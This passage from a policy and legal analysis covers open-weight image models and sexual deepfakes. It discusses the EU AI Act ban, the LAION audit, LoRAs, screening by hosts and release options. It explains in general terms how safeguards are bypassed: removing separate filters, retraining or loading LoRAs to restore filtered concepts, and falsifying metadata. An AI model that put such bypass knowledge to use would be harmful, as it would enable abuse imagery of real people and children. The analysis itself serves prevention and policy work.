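- legal advice on testing, any authorisation, and the names of staff with access to sensitive material;
- a regular comparison with the safeguards that similar companies use.

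The file should contain no prohibited images, which belong in the locked store for reports. It should also leave out prompts that defeated the safeguards, because a detailed account of a successful test could come close to the kind of guidance that is illegal to possess in England and Wales. Section 111 allows ministers to protect authorised testers from this offence too, but until they do, it is safer to record only the category of the request, the safeguard that failed and the correction.

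## Deciding whether and how to release open weights

Most of these safeguards work only while the provider runs the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can make copies that nobody can recall. Publishing therefore determines which parts of a refusal policy will still constrain people who download the model.

### What the developer gives up

A company that hosts a model can screen a prompt before the model acts on it, tighten a filter quickly and close an offender's account. After publishing the weights, the developer can do none of this for the copies that other people run. Users can leave out a filter that came as a separate program, and people with some technical skill can train the model further until it stops refusing.

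Once a model's weights are public, a correction reaches only the users who choose to install it. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model when its developer finds that it too readily produces undressed images of people and publishes a better version. If 99% of them switch, the 1,000 who keep the old version probably include most of those who liked the fault.

After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still learn a little about how people use it. Mai and colleagues explain that hosting sites record how often people download a model, which base model an add-on modifies, and what sample pictures uploaders attach. Uploaders supply much of this information and can falsify it, and the sites can't track a file once it moves to a private forum. Some developers require contact details and acceptance of a usage policy before a download, so they know who took a copy but can't control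 its use. Watermarks may help too, though studies disagree on whether they survive further training.

The loss of control that comes with releasing open weights matters more where creating the content is itself a crime, because no company can stop someone from generating the picture on their own computer.

### Safeguards that stay with the weights

Leaving material out of the training data is the safeguard most likely to last, because users cannot remove it as they could a separate component, although they can supply the missing material themselves.

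Cretu, Kireev and colleagues used children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse images. They found that further training on pictures of children could restore the concept that filtering had removed, even if the original filtering had been perfect. They concluded that current filtering offers limited protection for hosted models and none for open-weight models. Filtering also made the models worse at depicting children in innocent scenes.

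Filtering the training data doesn't stop someone who can train a model, but most people who might want a fake nude of a colleague have never done so. Filtering stops them until somebody with the skill trains the model to make such images and shares the result as a LoRA, so its value depends partly on whether hosting sites remove those files.

The evidence on video is less experimental. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that a few open-weight models had become the main tools for making realistic sexual deepfake videos, as had happened earlier with still images. The paper attributes the earlier harm mainly to a small number of image models that developers had trained on web data containing pornography and released with weak safeguards. This pattern suggests that developers' choices matter, but we can't tell from it how much abuse a cleaner model would have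 prevented, since offenders might have adapted that model instead.

### Stable Diffusion and LAION

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, together with academic researchers and the company Runway. The early versions were trained on parts of the LAION-5B dataset. They came with a filter that blanked out images it classified as explicit, but the filter was a separate program on the user's own computer, so the user could remove it.

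Runway published version 1.5 that October, while Stability AI was still holding it back. Stability AI asked Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, to take the file down, then dropped the request. When several organisations hold the same weights, the least cautious one can make the release decision for all of them.

Stability AI used a strict automated filter to remove explicit pictures from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. The filter also discarded many ordinary pictures of people, and users complained about how the model drew human bodies. Two weeks later the company released version 2.1, trained with a looser filter. Many users stayed with version 1.5, and a developer that has already released a model's weights can't make anyone switch to a later version trained on cleaner data.

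The abuse images came to light in December 2023, more than a year after the first release, when David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit of LAION-5B. The dataset contains web addresses and captions, not the pictures themselves. Thiel selected entries that LAION's software had rated as probably explicit and checked them against hash lists and with classifiers. Child-protection specialists confirmed matches. The audit found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside checks confirmed 1,008.

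The confirmed entries amount to roughly one in every five or six million. Thiel could check only part of the collection, and many links no longer worked, so the true number was probably higher. He thought the images had probably influenced the models, but that a model's ability to combine sexual content with innocent pictures of children might matter more. Removing the images from the dataset therefore might not have made Stable Diffusion safe.

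LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it published a new version without 2,236 links that child-protection organisations had helped it identify, but this did not change the models already trained on the original. Thiel had also recommended that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had safeguards. Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, nearly two years after publishing it, but other people's copies and adaptations remained. Steven Anderegg, the defendant in the Wisconsin case, allegedly made his images with Stable Diffusion on his own laptop.

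An audit before training would have taken little effort compared with what followed. Hash lists of known abuse images existed in 2022, and LAION's software had already flagged many of the entries that Thiel examined.

### The original developer under the AI Act

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from most of the Act's rules, but not from the prohibitions in Article 5. The nudification ban therefore applies to open systems as well as commercial apps.

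Under Recital 12 of the European Union regulation, when someone reports a way round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, for example as open source. A developer who can't change other people's copies can still publish a corrected version, withdraw the old one and warn the sites that host copies.

The allowance appears only in the recital's sentence about correction, and the recital doesn't lower the standard for preventive measures in open releases. If anything, a developer who can't correct the model later has more reason to prevent misuse before publishing it.

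Article 5 applies to a general system only if users can obtain the prohibited material "without requiring significant technical modification". Retraining a model to restore something it never learned is probably a significant modification, so a developer who cleaned the data thoroughly has a good argument that the ban doesn't apply. Running the model without a separate filter probably isn't a significant modification. LoRAs, which are add-on files that change what a model can produce, fall between the two. Training one takes some skill, but loading someone else's may take a few clicks. The developer would argue that the add-on's maker did the modifying, while a regulator could reply that the developer knew such files were widely available.

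In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) asked legislators to settle who is liable when a third party removes a model's safeguards and builds a new application. They argued that the third party should be liable, not the provider of the underlying model. The final wording supports their position, but Article 5 contains no explicit rule for dividing responsibility.

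It is also unclear whether weights alone are an "AI system". Recital 97 of the original AI Act describes models as components that need additions, such as a user interface, to become systems. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on a Swedish digital-rights blog, Alexandersson (2026) doubts that the ban covers distributing bare weights in the same way as a finished system. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had wanted safeguards in the underlying models as well, but the new points in Article 5 mention only systems.

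This reading would reward the wrong behaviour, because the ban would cover a developer who packaged a model with an interface and a safety filter but might not cover one who published only the weights. A court might avoid that result by treating weights, instructions and ready-made software published together as one system. Developers shouldn't rely on the exemption, because most releases of image models include enough code to run them.

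The ban may also cover older models. It concerns placing a system on the market, and developers published many of today's model files before it took effect on 2 December 2026. Recital 39, which deals with the separate rules for high-risk systems, refers to later units of an existing model as continuing to be "placed on the market". If the same idea applies to downloads, a developer who still offers a 2023 model could be in breach. The German study of provider liability reaches a similar result by assessing safeguards at the moment of access.

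The Commission may clarify some of this in its guidelines on the ban. It has published a draft and will accept comments until 8 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The same announcement explains that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or enforce the ban directly in court, so a developer could face legal action even if regulators don't act. Small firms have a lower cap on fines, but Jarovsky notes that for this ban the lower cap doesn't cover "small mid-caps", the next size up.

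### People who make specialised LoRAs

The maker of a LoRA for undressing people is in the weakest legal position of anyone in the chain, because they chose the file's narrow purpose. The English generator offences cover things made or adapted for such use, and the German study places most of the accomplice risk on whoever modified the model last. Unlike the developer of a general-purpose model, the LoRA's maker can't easily claim that nearly all users do something harmless with it.

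It is uncertain whether EU law prohibits sharing a model modified to undress people. Alexandersson writes that someone who fine-tunes an open model or makes a LoRA for this purpose is the provider of a prohibited system, and that sharing the file in the EU is illegal. But a full set of weights may not count as a system, and a LoRA, which does nothing without those weights, is even less likely to count as one. The AI Act also defines making a system available on the market as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Someone who sells LoRAs or earns money from a popular account meets that condition more clearly than a hobbyist who posts one file.

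The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal use, so the Act also does not cover someone who runs the LoRA at home for private purposes, although Alexandersson says it does. A hobbyist's LoRA on a neighbour's computer could therefore fall outside the Act entirely, leaving the case to national criminal law.

A LoRA that reproduces only a person's face is harder to judge. Mai and colleagues give the example of an offender who combines such a LoRA with a general inpainting model. Neither file is a generator of intimate images by itself, but together they can produce them. Under section 66I, the English offence for adult images, a court would ask what a reasonable person would think the file was for. That person would be more likely to suspect a face LoRA of a schoolteacher in a collection of pornographic models than one of an actor on a site for film fans.

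Mai and colleagues cite a proposal to make liability for a fine-tuned model depend on whether the tuning added a harmful capability that the base model lacked. This test works well for a LoRA that teaches nudity to a model that couldn't produce it, but badly for face LoRAs, whose makers could say that the base model already produced nudes and they had added only a likeness. Any such test should treat the likeness as a capability too, because it is what makes the picture depict a victim.

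### Sites that host other people's models

The figure of 35,000 add-ons and model variants mentioned at the beginning comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025). The study found that people had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and that 96% depicted women. Each file can reproduce a real person's likeness, and many of the files' makers advertised them for sexual use. These figures don't show how many intimate images people made, since one download can lead to none or to thousands.

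In a 2026 test, a European watchdog found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). Only 3% of tools had any moderation, though that figure must have come from a larger group. Nine is a small sample, but these were prominent tools and the testers didn't need elaborate prompts.

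Once it starts, the English offence covering tools for making child abuse images will protect hosts only if they didn't know about an upload and acted promptly on finding out. Hosts may be tempted not to look, but that is a poor strategy because victims and charities send reports, and a specific report can give the host knowledge of the upload. The Online Safety Act separately requires services that carry user content to take proportionate steps against illegal material.

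In the EU, hosts have similar protection under the Digital Services Act. The Act's definition of illegal content includes information connected with an unlawful activity, which could cover a page offering a prohibited AI system. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Google Search, Meta and two app stores how they prevent the spread of nudification apps. The Commission did not name any site that hosts models in its announcement.

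A site that hosts model weights and also lets visitors run the models on its servers has less excuse for failing to block illegal content, because it can filter prompts and images like any other hosted provider. Rules written for passive storage may not protect it.

### Screening a model without running it

Asking an uploaded model for an illegal picture could itself be a crime, so researchers have looked for signs in the model's weights and internal activity instead. Mai and colleagues describe two methods.

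In Gaussian probing, the host attaches the LoRA to a base model and feeds in random noise. It records the numbers that pass between the model's layers, without producing a finished picture. A classifier then compares these numbers with patterns from known LoRAs. Researchers have used this method to detect LoRAs specialised for CSAM.

The other method measures how accurately the model reconstructs pictures of a subject it shouldn't have learned. If it reconstructs them much more accurately than other models do, it has probably learned the subject. To test for abuse images, the host would need either reference pictures that it can't lawfully hold or a hotline willing to run the test.

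Both methods detect a category of content, such as explicit imagery, rather than a particular person. Suppose a woman finds a LoRA with her name on it and asks the site to remove it. The site would have to generate a nude image of her to check whether the LoRA can produce one. Some researchers have partly reconstructed training pictures of a person from LoRA weights alone, so a site may eventually be able to match her photograph with the file. Until then, it can remove any LoRA of a private person who objects, unless the uploader can show that the person agreed. This rule is simpler because the site doesn't have to prove what the file can do.

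Hosts can also check a file's metadata, since explicit LoRAs tend to have different training settings from others, although uploaders can delete or change this information. Fingerprints that link an altered model to its parent would help hosts find re-uploads, but current techniques are unreliable. Hosts should therefore use screening to decide which files a trained reviewer looks at first, and should still review later complaints about files that passed.

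### Whether weights could count as stored images

English and American guidance treats data that software can convert into an illegal picture as the picture itself. If the same approach covered model weights, a person who downloaded a model could be guilty of possessing every abuse image it contained, and a site that hosted the model could be distributing those images.

The better test of whether a model's weights count as an illegal picture is whether someone can recover a particular existing picture from them. Weights, unlike a compressed photograph, don't correspond to one particular picture. If the ability to produce an illegal picture were enough, almost every capable image model would count as one, and Parliament would hardly have needed a separate offence for generators.

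Image models can sometimes reproduce pictures from their training data. In a 2023 study of Stable Diffusion that Mai and colleagues cite, researchers examined 350,000 of the most frequently duplicated training pictures and recovered near copies of 109, or about one in 3,200. Pictures that appeared only once would be much harder to recover. A general model is therefore unlikely to reproduce an abuse image that occurred once among billions of pictures, but it might reproduce one that appeared many times.

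The argument that a model file holds its training images is stronger for a LoRA trained on a few pictures of one victim. Small files of this kind often memorise their training data, which also makes it easier for researchers to tell what they were trained on. It is unclear how exact a recovered copy must be, or how easy to recover, before a court would say that the file holds the image. Researchers also can't freely test whether a picture can be recovered, because recovering it would mean making it again.

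Courts have reached different results on the same issue in copyright law. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because the model did not store them. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics that they could reproduce almost word for word. These were first-instance rulings under other statutes. They are still compatible with a test based on recovery, since the Munich court had evidence that the models reproduced particular works.

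For a general model with clean training data, the risk of prosecution on this theory is remote. The theory still gives developers another reason to audit and deduplicate their data before training, since both steps reduce the chance that the weights retain an illegal picture.

### The dispute over open release

Open weights let independent researchers study a model without its developer's permission. The screening methods above depend on that access, as does much of the work on removing unwanted concepts. Open weights also let small companies build products without relying on a few large providers that could raise prices or withdraw a service. Open models protect privacy too. A patient who wants to see the likely result of breast surgery, or a couple making pictures of themselves, can keep the photographs on their own computer and stay out of the database of faces that a consent check creates.

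Opponents reply that the same privacy protects someone making fake nudes of a neighbour. Open release removes the hosted provider, which is usually the only other party able to stop someone from creating illegal content in private. That leaves the criminal law, which is hard to enforce. People already use open models this way, since most of the sexual fakes in the 4chan study described earlier came from open-source models.

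Supporters of openness often answer that one more release adds little when capable models already circulate. Mai and colleagues cite a framework for measuring this "uplift", the extra harm a model makes possible beyond existing tools, but its creators acknowledge that crime of this kind is hard to measure. The answer is persuasive for a model no better than those already available, but it fails for one that makes video more realistic or needs fewer photographs of the victim. Developers can also keep using it as an excuse, because every release adds to the models that the next developer can point to.

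Alexandersson raises a different concern, that strict European rules will push people towards less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. Determined offenders may well switch to those models. But many others use whatever is easiest to find, so for them it matters whether well-known developers and hosting sites supply the capability ready-made.

I think the case against releasing open weights is strongest for models that can easily make photorealistic nudes of real people, and weak for image models in general. Research, competition and private use mostly don't require that ability. Some medical and artistic work does, but developers could support much of it through a hosted service or by giving the weights to identified institutions.

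### The releaser's options

| Option | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model hosted | The developer can see misuse, correct the model and suspend users | Users must send their pictures to a company, and outsiders can study less |
| Give weights to vetted institutions under contract | Outside research continues, and the developer knows who holds copies | One leak makes the release public; established institutions get in more easily |
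| Host first and publish later | Real requests reveal faults before the release becomes irreversible | Competitors wait, and misuse may change after release |
| Publish weights trained on carefully cleaned data | The capability isn't ready-made, which also helps under Article 5 | Others can teach it to the model, and people or medical images may look worse |
| Publish a fully capable model with separate filters | It is cheap and preserves every lawful use | Users can leave the filters out, so it offers little protection and a poor legal defence |

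A developer can combine these options. It could host a model for six months, use the record of what people tried to make to decide what to leave out, and then publish a version trained on cleaner data. The hosted version could keep abilities that the public version lacks.

Before publishing the weights, the developer should also test how easily further training can restore what was left out of the training data. It can leave out a harmless concept, then train the model on that concept and record how much data and computing time the model needs to learn it. A harmless stand-in may mislead, as in other tests, but if an hour of training on a home computer restores the concept, omitting nudity is unlikely to work for long either. In that case the developer should offer the model only as a hosted service, or publish the weights only after removing much more of what the model would need to depict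 real people sexually.
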